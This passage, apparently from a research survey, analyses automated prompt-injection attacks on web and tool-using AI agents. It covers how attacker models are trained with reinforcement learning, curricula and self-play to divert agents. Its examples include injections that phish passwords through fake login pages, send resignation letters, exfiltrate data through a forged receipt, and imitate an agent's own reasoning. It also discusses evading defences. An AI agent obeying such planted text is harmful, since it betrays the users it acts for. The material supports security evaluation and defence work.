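Checking the agent's actions from outside looks more promising. *ShieldAgent* (2025) adapted AdvWeb to mislead a different web agent into breaking stated policies, such as restrictions on access, and then tested whether several guard systems could tell the unsafe runs from safe ones. GPT-4o, given all the policies at once, correctly judged 75.8% of the cases with planted page content. The *ShieldAgent* guard, which checks each action against the rules that apply to it, one by one, correctly judged 91.7% and raised false alarms on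 4.0% of safe runs, though it took about 34 seconds per run compared with about 7. This kind of guard only has to recognise that an action breaks a rule, so it can work without detecting the injected text. But the attacks were made without the guard in place, and an attacker model trained against it might do better.

### How far the 97.5% can be taken

These tests assume a powerful attacker that can edit the page's code, knows which element the agent will use next, and puts its text there. The attacker must leave the page's appearance unchanged, which Xu and colleagues write as $I(h) = I(h_{adv})$, where $h$ is the original code, $h_{adv}$ is the altered code, and $I$ turns code into the picture a user sees. This condition hides the attack from the user, but also from any agent that works only from screenshots. Even SeeAct can encounter the injection only in its second stage, when it matches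 its described action to the page's code.

Several later papers object to the assumption. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts AdvWeb among the attacks that somebody who can only buy advertising space could not carry out, since an advertisement consists of visible text, images and links. Its hand-designed advertisements got agents to click in more than 60% of trials in most settings. That suggests a weaker attacker can still be dangerous, although getting an agent to click on an advertisement is much easier than getting it to buy one particular wrong share.

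Hidden text is nevertheless common on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected injections that people had planted on web pages and found many of them in elements that browsers do not show. AdvAgent's placement is therefore realistic for an attacker who owns the page. Across 13 models, the collected injections took effect 1.1% of the time when the model received the page as HTML and 3.9% when it received plain text. The lower figure doesn't show that the models resisted the injections, because some of the HTML failures occurred when the model produced no usable output. It is hard to judge from these figures how much more dangerous a trained model would make such attackers, because the two studies used different agents and goals.

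The planted action is also close to the one the agent would have taken, since only the argument changes. The agent does not have to abandon its task, open an unfamiliar page or send data to a stranger, any of which might make the attack easier for a model to detect. The success rate for swapping one company's name for another probably overstates how well the same attacker model would do at attacks that require such steps.

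Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *MUZZLE* that AdvAgent worked on frozen copies of pages and never ran in a functioning web environment. Each trial scored a single step and ended with SeeAct's action, before any order went through or any confirmation page could reveal the wrong name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that agents then finished too few tasks for whole-task tests to be informative. That was a reasonable choice in 2024, but Evtimov and colleagues later found a large gap between how often attacks diverted an agent and how often they achieved the attacker's goal, which is a reason not to read AdvAgent's 97.5% as a rate of completed thefts.

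### Later tests on newer agents

GPT-4V dates from 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, and developers have since trained their models to resist injections. Two other groups have run attacks they call AdvAgent on later models, with much lower success rates.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran the closer replication in *Genesis*. They used the same four domains, number of training tasks and exact-match rule, but 600 test tasks instead of 200. They attacked SeeAct and a second agent, WebExperT, each running on three models. They also tested EIA, an earlier attack that hides hand-designed instructions in a page's code. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each attack succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

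| Target model | SeeAct: AdvAgent | SeeAct: EIA | WebExperT: AdvAgent | WebExperT: EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.0 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 12.7 |

These rates count success within ten attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt succeeds. GPT-5's 20.0% would correspond to about 2.2% per attempt if all tasks were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent. If the attack always worked on some tasks and never on the others, the rate per attempt would be 20.0%. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

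The fall from 97.5% to 43.6% is too large for progress in the target models alone to explain. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month Google announced Gemini 1.5 Flash, and AdvAgent had scored 99.8% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Differences in implementation must account for some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used the same three large models to run the target agents and the attack methods, so it is unclear what role a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model played in their version of AdvAgent. Researchers also rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, and Zhang and colleagues were presenting a competing method, which reached 53.0% against SeeAct with GPT-4o.

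The comparisons within the table are more informative, because one group ran them all under one set of rules. With both agents, AdvAgent and the hand-designed attack did worse on GPT-5 than on the two older models, so the newer model does seem harder to mislead. AdvAgent beat the hand-designed attack in all six cases, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Training on successes and failures evidently helped here too, but the advantage was far smaller than the gap between 97.5% and 0% in the original test.

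*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower success rates. On its web agent, an attack labelled AdvAgent succeeded in 0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.5% with GPT-4o mini, 5.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 13.9% with Qwen3-VL-235B. These numbers are weak evidence about the trained attacker model, because Feng and colleagues rebuilt each attack as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches an agent to harmful behaviour, in one component of the agent. They describe no training of an attacker model on the new targets. An attack with the same label succeeded 95.1% of the time against a simulated driving agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, a setting with no web pages.

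Neither study shows what AdvAgent would achieve if someone collected a new record against a current agent and carefully repeated both training stages. Collecting the record would be the first difficulty. If the model replacing GPT-4 as candidate writer succeeded on only a few pages, most of the others would yield no examples or pairs to train on.

A low success rate for an attacker that cannot adjust is poor evidence that an agent is safe. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven recent agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker that revised its text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revision, the rate rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, to 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and to between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five. AdvAgent falls between these two kinds of attacker. It writes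 new text for every page, but after training it cannot adjust what it writes in response to the target's behavior.

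## Learning during the attack when successes are rare

Unlike AdvAgent's training, online reinforcement learning tests the attacker model's own injections as it learns. The model writes a batch of injections, the target agent runs with them, and the results are used to update the model's weights before it writes the next batch. The model learns nothing from a batch if every attempt scores the same. Such batches are common against well-defended agents because almost every early attempt fails.

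### Scoring attempts against one another

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one attacker's goal and one context, the model writes a group of $K$ injections. Each goes to the target and earns a reward $R_i$, in the simplest case 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Chen and colleagues give the advantage of injection $i$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, as

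$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

With eight injections and one success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success gets $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. With four successes out of eight, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. With seven, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65, so the rarer outcome always has the larger weight.

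Training then makes injections with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Clipping limits the size of each update so that a single group doesn't change the model too much. A penalty also helps keep the model close to its starting point, much as the reference model does in DPO.

If all eight injections fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the attacker learns nothing from the eight runs of the target. The same happens if all eight succeed.

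Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group contains both outcomes. If each injection for a task succeeds with probability $s$, the chance is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups of eight contain any success. The last column below divides eight by the chance that a group contains both successes and failures.

| Success rate of one attempt | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Target runs per mixed group |
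|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 104 |
| 10% | 57% | about 14 |
| 50% | 99% | about 8 |
| 90% | 57% | about 14 |

Larger groups don't help much. At a 1% success rate, about 15% of groups of sixteen are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures, but each group takes twice as many runs as a group of eight, so it takes about 108 runs to get one mixed group.

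The distribution of successes across tasks also matters. An attacker that always succeeds on 1% of tasks and never on the others also has a 1% success rate, but none of its groups contains both successes and failures. The full formula in *Climbing the Hill* accounts for this by averaging over tasks.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this problem. Plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but stayed near zero against models with built-in defences, even after long training.

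### Comparing one failure with another

Chen and colleagues' method, AutoInject, gets a training signal from failures by having a second language model guess which of two injections is closer to working. AutoInject keeps the best injection found so far. The feedback model, usually GPT-4o mini, reads that injection and a new one, reasons about both, and answers whether the new one is more likely to succeed. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a comparison score, $r^{\text{pref}}$, and the whole reward is

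$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}.$$

Here $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the planted action happened and $r^{\text{util}}$ whether the agent also completed the user's task. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.7 and 0.3, while $\gamma$ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 as the attack uses up its budget, so that real outcomes count for more later.

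Suppose all eight injections fail and the agent never completes the user's task. If the feedback model scores one injection 0.7 and the other seven 0.2, the first gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same values as if it alone had succeeded. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect the advantages. For the same reason, lowering $\gamma$ to 0.1 wouldn't change them. $\gamma$ matters only in groups where the real outcomes also differ.

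A wrong guess by the feedback model can therefore change the attacker as much as a real success does. The feedback model also has little information, because it reads the two texts and the two goals but not the target's response.

AutoInject's attacker is a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes a short addition to a hand-written injection. It starts over for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, and may run the target up to 260 times, in about 32 groups of eight. At a 1% success rate, two or three of those groups would contain a success. AutoInject stops as soon as one injection triggers the planted action and leaves the user's task intact, so any useful learning must happen before then. The process is therefore closer to a guided search on one problem than to learning a general skill, although some of the resulting texts also work on other tasks and models.

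### What the comparison is worth

Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on AgentDojo, where agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages by calling software tools. The table gives the percentage of task pairs on which each attack succeeded. The templates are six hand-written injections, and the table shows only the best one for each target. The search method uses the same reward and number of runs as AutoInject, but it randomly replaces 30% of the tokens in the best text so far and keeps the result if it scores higher.

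| Target model | Best template | Search with the same score | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6 | 4.8 | 11.5 |

The comparison with templates favors AutoInject, because a template is one fixed text, whereas AutoInject gets credit for a pair if any of up to 260 attempts works. Search is a fairer comparison, and AutoInject's advantage over it is large on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 3 to 7 points on the other models. That search is also crude, since it relies on random replacement. Chen and colleagues rebuilt a stronger method from Nasr and colleagues' work, in which a language model proposes the changes. It roughly matched AutoInject on two small open models, but on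 banking tasks with GPT-5 nano it succeeded on 13.9% of pairs, compared with AutoInject's 36.6%. However, the rebuilt version used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 260 runs, while the original used Gemini 2.5 Pro and 800 runs.

They also removed parts of AutoInject to see what each contributed, using the 144 banking pairs:

| Version | GPT-5 nano | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6% | 97.7% |
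| Without comparison feedback | 25.0% | 95.1% |
| Without GRPO | 19.4% | 88.3% |
| Without either | 17.4% | 90.5% |

On GPT-4.1 nano, an untrained attacker with 260 tries succeeded on 90.5% of pairs, so learning added little. On GPT-5 nano, learning roughly doubled the success rate. Comparison feedback alone raised the untrained attacker's success rate by 2 percentage points and GRPO alone raised it by about 8, but the two together raised it by 19. The feedback evidently helps mainly by giving GRPO something to learn from. These differences are imprecise because there were only 144 pairs, and the 95% intervals for the full method (29% to 45%) and the version without comparison feedback (19% to 33%) overlap.

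The version without comparison has one other signal, which is whether the agent completes the user's task. If all eight attacks fail but the agent completes the task in some runs, the injections from those runs score higher, and GRPO reinforces them. This pushes the attacker towards text that the agent ignores, and may be one reason GRPO gained so little without the feedback model.

Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5 nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80.4% without an attack. They attribute the increase to the reward for preserving the user's task. At least part of it comes from how they measure completion, because an attacked pair counts as completed if any successful injection also left the task intact, and the attacker had many tries at finding one.

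Comparison feedback can get in the way when successes are common. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a similar attacker to make models begin a reply with a chosen word. The attacker succeeded often by about step 200, and the researchers set the comparison weight to zero because comparison feedback had pushed early training towards texts that were different instead of effective. They tested single replies, not agents.

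### Borrowing successes from an easier target

Wen and colleagues' method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker simultaneously against the defended target model and an easier one, usually Llama 3.1 8B. An injection earns the full reward if it works on both models and part of the reward if it works on only one.

Suppose an injection earns a reward of 1 if it works on both models and 0.5 if it works on only one. In a group of eight, four injections fail completely, three work only on the easy model and one works on both. Their advantages are then about −0.90, +0.54 and +1.98, respectively. If only successes on the defended model counted, the three partial successes would rank no higher than the complete failures.

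Once every injection works on the easy model, seven of the eight might earn 0.5 and the other 1. The advantages are then −0.38 and +2.65, the same as for one success in eight, so only the defended model still affects what the attacker learns. If all eight work on the easy model and none on the defended one, learning stops. The attacker therefore needs to find a few injections that also work on the defended model while it is still learning to beat the easy one. Wen and colleagues saw such injections in the middle of training. Switching to the defended model after training on the easy one worked badly, because the attacker had already specialised in the easy model's weaknesses.

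They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is meant to preserve a model's general abilities, which an attacker doesn't need, and even a small one left the attacker noticeably weaker.

On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, where the untrained attacker had scored 0%. It reached 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5, in the latter case after training that also included GPT-5 mini as a target. The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, which the Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 results contradict.

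InjecAgent is an easy test for an attacker, because the agent has only two tools and one of them is the tool the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the environment's tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues estimated a ceiling by giving the agents the attacker's instructions as if the user had sent them, and the agents carried them out only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively. Much of the agents' apparent resistance on AgentDojo was therefore an inability to do the attacker's task, and more capable agents would remove that obstacle.

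Chen and colleagues object that an attacker can seldom run a weaker model in the target's environment. That is true when the target is a commercial agent with private tools. But an attacker who can build a rough copy of the environment, as anyone can with a public benchmark, can run any model in it.

### Keeping rare successes from ending the search

Even when a few attempts succeed, GRPO can train the attacker to repeat them with little variation. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *PISmith*. When the attacker finds a text that works, training makes that wording more probable, so the next group of texts resembles it more closely. The attacker then tries fewer new ideas and finds fewer new successes. Eventually the texts in each group are nearly identical and all earn the same reward, so learning stops. *PIPETTE* (2026) likewise notes that standard GRPO can settle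 on a narrow, repetitive set of injections.

The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. PISmith gives the attacker an entropy bonus that is larger when successes are rare. The bonus applies only when entropy has fallen below a set level, because a permanent bonus would push the attacker towards random, incoherent text.

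This refines what RL-Hammer does with the penalty. The penalty can be written as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting point. The term $-H(\pi)$ favours variety, and the term $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ ties the attacker to the starting model. RL-Hammer drops both. PISmith drops the tie and keeps a controlled version of the push for variety.

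PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful injections when they are rare. With a multiplier of 4, a lone success in a group of eight would get +10.6 instead of +2.65, while each failure would stay at −0.38. In ordinary GRPO, the success already weighs as much as the seven failures combined, so Yin and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that failures drown it out. There is still a good reason to give the success extra weight, because it shows a wording that works, while a failure rules out only one wording.

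They tested both changes against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist injections, on 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks. The average success rate of a single attempt was:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |

Giving successes extra weight is nearly useless if the attacker has stopped exploring, because there are hardly any successes. RL-Hammer, run with the same starting model and training examples, averaged 48%.

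PISmith's lead over RL-Hammer was smaller in tests with agents. On InjecAgent with GPT-5 nano as the target, PISmith succeeded in 95% of single attempts, RL-Hammer in 86% and plain GRPO in 11%. On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded in 62% of single attempts against GPT-4o mini and 24% against GPT-5 nano. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 78% of cases against GPT-4o mini and 38% against GPT-5 nano. Adding tasks from a second benchmark to the training data raised the GPT-5 nano figures to 52% for one attempt and 75% for ten, so the narrower training data had limited the attacker's success.

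AutoInject had a success rate of only 11.5% against the same model on AgentDojo, even with many more attempts per task pair. But PISmith's attacker is much larger, at 4 billion parameters, and learned from a collection of tasks that included some of the test tasks, while AutoInject's attacker starts learning from scratch for each pair.

### When the attacker never succeeds at all

These remedies work poorly when the attacker almost never succeeds. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on AgentDyn, a harder tool-calling benchmark related to AgentDojo. Both methods scored 0% against both models, even with ten attempts per case. An entropy bonus cannot help when there are no successes to amplify, and RL-Hammer's easy target was too unlike the hard one for anything learned on it to transfer.

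Their solution is a curriculum, in which the attacker trains against a series of increasingly resistant models and keeps its weights from one to the next. An attacker trained first on GPT-5 nano and then on Luna succeeded against Luna within ten attempts in 87.5% of cases. After further training on Terra, its success rate within ten attempts was 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. With a single attempt, it succeeded in 69.6% of cases against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

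Successive targets have to be close enough in difficulty. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-5 nano as the first target, success against Luna within ten attempts was only 1.4%. An attacker that went from GPT-5 nano straight to Terra reached 1.6%. In both cases the attacker had learned to beat its first target but almost never succeeded against the next one, so nearly all its groups again contained only failures. Yin and colleagues therefore test the attacker on each candidate target before training and choose the most resistant one against which it sometimes succeeds.

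The procedure fails if there is no such model. A target much more resistant than every other available model would be hard to attack this way. However, these results suggest that a 0% success rate for an attacker trained directly against a target is weak evidence that the target is that much more resistant than the others.

### From tool calls to web pages

AgentDojo, AgentDyn and InjecAgent test agents that call documented software tools and read the text they return, such as the body of an email, but none has the agent operate a browser. Many of the targets were also small models, such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, or models from 2024 and 2025, with the GPT-5.6 tests as the main exception. A browser agent has to load pages, find the right elements and often take many steps before anyone can tell whether the attack worked. Each attempt therefore takes longer and can fail in more ways, so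 successes may be even rarer.

The closest published equivalent for web agents is Hashmi and colleagues' attacker, which learns in a simulated web with group-based advantages like GRPO's. They make uniform groups less common by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. A separate model proposes tasks and is rewarded most for those the agent completes about half the time, where mixed groups are most likely. The attacker is rewarded only for turning a success into a failure, so it then trains only on tasks that the agent usually completes without an attack.

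The attacker improved over three rounds of training. The original agent completed 74.9% of tasks without an attack, 51.1% against the attacker from round one, 48.0% against round two's and 45.1% against round three's. But Kimi K3, a much larger general-purpose model not trained for this job, cut completion to 23.0% under the same rules. One reason may be that Kimi K3 requested an injection in at least 95% of runs, while the trained attackers did so in 67% to 81%. However, the simulated page showed the text Kimi K3 requested in only 72% to 81% of runs.

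This result is a useful check on the others, many of which compare a small trained attacker with fixed templates or with the same small model untrained. A capable model with no special training may be a stronger baseline. However, Hashmi and colleagues' attackers had an easier goal, because any failure of the user's task counted as a success. Training probably matters more when the attacker needs the agent to take one exact action, such as buying company B's shares. Hashmi and colleagues also measured all the attacks inside the simulator and used a real browser only to test the agent's ordinary competence.

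Wallace and colleagues include web pages more directly in training OpenAI's attacker model. In some of the training environments, the target works from screenshots, as OpenAI's Atlas browser agent does. The attacker can change only a fixed part of the page in these environments, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. This is much closer than AdvAgent's hidden code to what an advertiser or commenter could do.

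## Attackers that test and revise before committing

Someone who can test an attack on their own account doesn't need to try a first draft on a victim. Some automated attackers also test first. They run candidates on a copy of the target agent, use the results to revise the text, and submit only the final version.

An attacker model can keep what it learns from these trials within the session, in a conversation or a stored collection of texts, or it can acquire it in its weights through training. AdvAgent relies only on its weights, while Chao and colleagues' jailbreak method relies only on the session. OpenAI's recent attacker models revise an injection within a session, and reinforcement learning over many sessions makes them better at revising.

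### Revising compared with trying again

An attacker could also spend its trials on unrelated attempts and keep whichever one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-s)^N$. With $s$ at 2% and ten attempts, that is about 18%. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that reading each failure adds two percentage points to the next attempt's chance of success, which rises from 2% on the first attempt to 20% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success is then about 69%. But revision can waste trials if the attacker keeps refining a bad idea instead of starting over.

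While developing GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with sequential ones. They used an attacker with fixed weights and chat exercises in which it had to make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction. The attacker either made its attempts independently or made the same number in sequence, reading the result of each. They counted an exercise as broken if any attempt worked. The sequential attacker broke more exercises for the same number of queries, and its lead was clearest when it was allowed many queries. Needing fewer attempts should matter even more for web agents, which take longer to run than a chat model takes to answer, but this experiment did not include web pages.

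### Searching without training the attacker

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. The program starts with a collection of injection templates that people wrote. In each round, it picks a promising template and has a small language model shorten, expand, rephrase or imitate it, or combine it with another. It then tests the new versions against the target agent on a sample of tasks and adds them to the collection with their scores. The only feedback it uses is whether each attack worked. A template's score is the share of tasks on which it worked, plus a bonus for tasks on which no earlier template had worked.

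The program must divide its trials between texts that have done well and texts it has hardly tried. It adapts a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the text with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average score of text $i$, $n_i$ the number of times the program has tried it and $N$ the number of trials so far. After 20 trials, a text that averaged 0.5 over ten of them gets $0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27$. One that averaged 0.3 over only two gets $0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03$, so the program tries it next. AgentVigil also counts each trial of a rewritten text as a trial of the texts it came from, so a family of similar texts gradually loses its bonus.

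The table gives the percentage of tasks broken on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a set of attack tasks for web agents that take in images as well as text.

| Target | Benchmark's own attacks | Starting templates | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38 | 63 | 71 |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36 | 54 | 70 |

Better starting templates accounted for most of the improvement over the benchmarks' own attacks: 25 of the 33 points gained on AgentDojo and 18 of the 34 on the web tasks. The search also depended on those templates, since progress stopped after about four rounds when Wang and colleagues started it from AgentDojo's own attacks.

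Searching made a much larger difference when the target had a defence. One defence repeats the user's request after every tool call. Against it, texts that AgentVigil had found on the undefended agent worked on only 12% of tasks, compared with 21% for the benchmark's own attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran the search again with the defence in place, the rate rose to 74%. The defence had stopped texts written for a different target, but an attacker who could test against it got around it. A similar mismatch may explain why texts developed on o3-mini worked on only 3% to 4% of AgentDojo tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentVigil never searched against Claude, so these figures don't show how well such a search would work.

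MUZZLE, Syros and colleagues' system for web agents, searches for both the wording of an injection and a place to put it. It runs the target agent on the user's ordinary task and records which parts of the pages the agent reads. A language model ranks the places where an attacker could write, such as comment fields. MUZZLE also has the agent carry out the attacker's goal as an ordinary task to learn the steps involved.

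MUZZLE then tests wordings in two stages. It first saves the request that the agent's language model receives when the agent reaches the chosen place, and puts different candidate texts into that request. This shows whether the model's next step would depart from the user's task, without running the browser each time. In the second stage, MUZZLE gives a promising candidate a full run on the working site.

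A judge model reads the full run and decides whether the agent ignored the injection, took up the attacker's goal without finishing it, or finished it. It also diagnoses failures. MUZZLE rewrites the text if the agent saw it and ignored it, and tries another place if the text never reached the agent or arrived cut off. AgentVigil would record both cases only as failures.

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on copies of four web applications: a site for software projects, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. They report that 100 searches, five for each combination of task, goal and agent, produced 44 attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. A person confirmed each one. In three of the attacks, text on one site led the agent to log in to another and do damage there. The most reliable attack, which succeeded in four of five searches, sent the agent to a fake login page presented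 as a verification step. GPT-4o typed the user's password into that page, though it had hesitated when told directly to reveal it.

Their records also show what revision added. In the 55 searches against BrowserUse, an open-source web agent, running on GPT-4o, the counts were:

| Rounds of revision | Agent took up the goal | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 9 |
| 1 | 43 | 14 |
| 2 | 43 | 16 |
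| Up to 5 | 43 | 18 |

The first version of the injection usually diverted the agent. Revision doubled the number of completed attacks, adding nine, mainly by getting diverted agents to finish the attack. Deleting a database table on another site was the hardest attack and never succeeded before the second revision. But Syros and colleagues did not compare revision with running the first text again. GPT-4o often dropped an attack halfway and went back to the user's task, so some of the extra successes may be due to chance.

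In a separate comparison, MUZZLE had a much higher success rate than in the main test, 86.7%, against 20% for *WASP*'s fixed templates. Syros and colleagues chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a complete attack, and ran each method ten times on each of three sites. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a successful injection works again. The chance that a search finds one is closer to the main test's 18 in 55.

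The placement of the injected text mattered as much as its wording. In a test on one goal with revision switched off, MUZZLE succeeded in two of five runs when it chose both the wording and the place. Fixed templates in the same place never succeeded. Neither did any text placed in the title of a project issue, because every text exceeded the title field's length limit and was cut off. With revision on, the judge could have noticed this and moved the text. All the target models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents had no dedicated defences against prompt injection, so a current product would probably be harder to attack.

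### Training an attacker to use its trials

AgentVigil and MUZZLE follow search procedures that their designers set in advance. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that decides for itself what to test and how to respond, and reinforcement learning improves those decisions. The attacker's target was the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

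While reasoning about an attack, the attacker model can send a candidate injection to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had encountered the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and retests it, several times if necessary, before committing to a final attack. The record is more informative than a simple report of failure because it can show, for example, that the agent noticed the instruction but dismissed it as irrelevant to the user's task.

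OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacks it was looking for take many steps, and their success is clear only at the end. In its main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. The announcement doesn't report how often such attacks worked or how much the training contributed beyond the simulator.

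### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of agent and trains the targets at the same time. Training an attacker and a defender against each other is called self-play. Wallace and colleagues start both from models that already reason well, then repeat these steps:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a point in the run where the attacker may change third-party content.
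2. The attacker receives some information about the situation, typically the user's latest message and the original content. It writes candidates and tests them on the defender.
3. The attacker submits one final injection, and the system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks the injection against the rules, inserts it and lets the defender continue.
5. Attacker and defender each receive a reward, and reinforcement learning updates both.

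The attacker earns its reward if the final injection obeys the rules and achieves the chosen goal. The defender must ignore the injection and complete the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. The two rewards are usually not exact opposites, because neither side succeeds when the defender resists the injection but fails the task.

The attacker is rewarded only for its final injection, so it benefits from checking that the injection works reliably. An injection that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five trials, but an attacker that submits it after one success will earn the reward only 30% of the time. Training should therefore favour attackers that test a promising injection more than once.

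Wallace and colleagues publish a session in which GPT-Red tested several wordings of an attack before submitting one. In this chat exercise, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it report a later one. GPT-Red wrote and ran a program that tried five wordings five times each. Four wordings worked every time and the fifth worked only once, so it submitted one of the four. Running the trials from a program also kept their full text out of GPT-Red's limited context, which left room for more trials.

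Testing within a session also makes rewards less sparse. With the invented figures above, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time and a session of ten revised attempts succeeds 69% of the time. About 15% of groups of eight single attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with 95% of groups of eight sessions if the final injection worked as it did in the trial. But each session would need up to ten runs of the target, so the attacker would get a more regular signal without necessarily using fewer runs.

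### Many defenders and ordinary tasks

As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new approaches. In a smaller experiment with chat exercises, the attacker's success rate rose when it discovered an approach, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to disregard earlier instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, and the defender treated this text as its own conclusions and acted on it. The improving defender serves the same purpose as the series of increasingly resistant targets in *Climbing the Hill*, but nobody has to choose the next target by hand.

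Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse on others. Self-play therefore seems to have taught the attacker more than its current opponent's weaknesses, at least on these exercises.

GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defenders because attackers in early runs with only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. To see what variety added, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many of them failed. The attacker had evidently used its trials to find what worked on each defender, which an attacker that doesn't test its injections cannot do.

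A varied group of defenders also needs varied tasks. OpenAI already had large collections of tasks for teaching its models to search the web, handle email and calendars, call software functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attack exercises by choosing a point where the agent reads content from an outsider and letting the attacker edit that content. Whenever OpenAI adds tasks to train its products, the attacker can train on them too.

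Two kinds of exercise involve web pages. In one, the agent reads the text of search results, and the attacker may rewrite the text of one site. In the other, which uses screenshots, the attacker must supply a picture for its part of the page. It can use an image generator, and it can look at the picture, test it and change its layout or wording before submitting it. In a related exercise with documents, GPT-Red produced a convincing receipt from the coffee company in the scenario, adding a web address that would have sent the user's data to the attacker.

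GPT-Red had less training with images than with text, and Wallace and colleagues want to improve this. Its results with text may therefore overstate how well it attacks web agents that work from screenshots.

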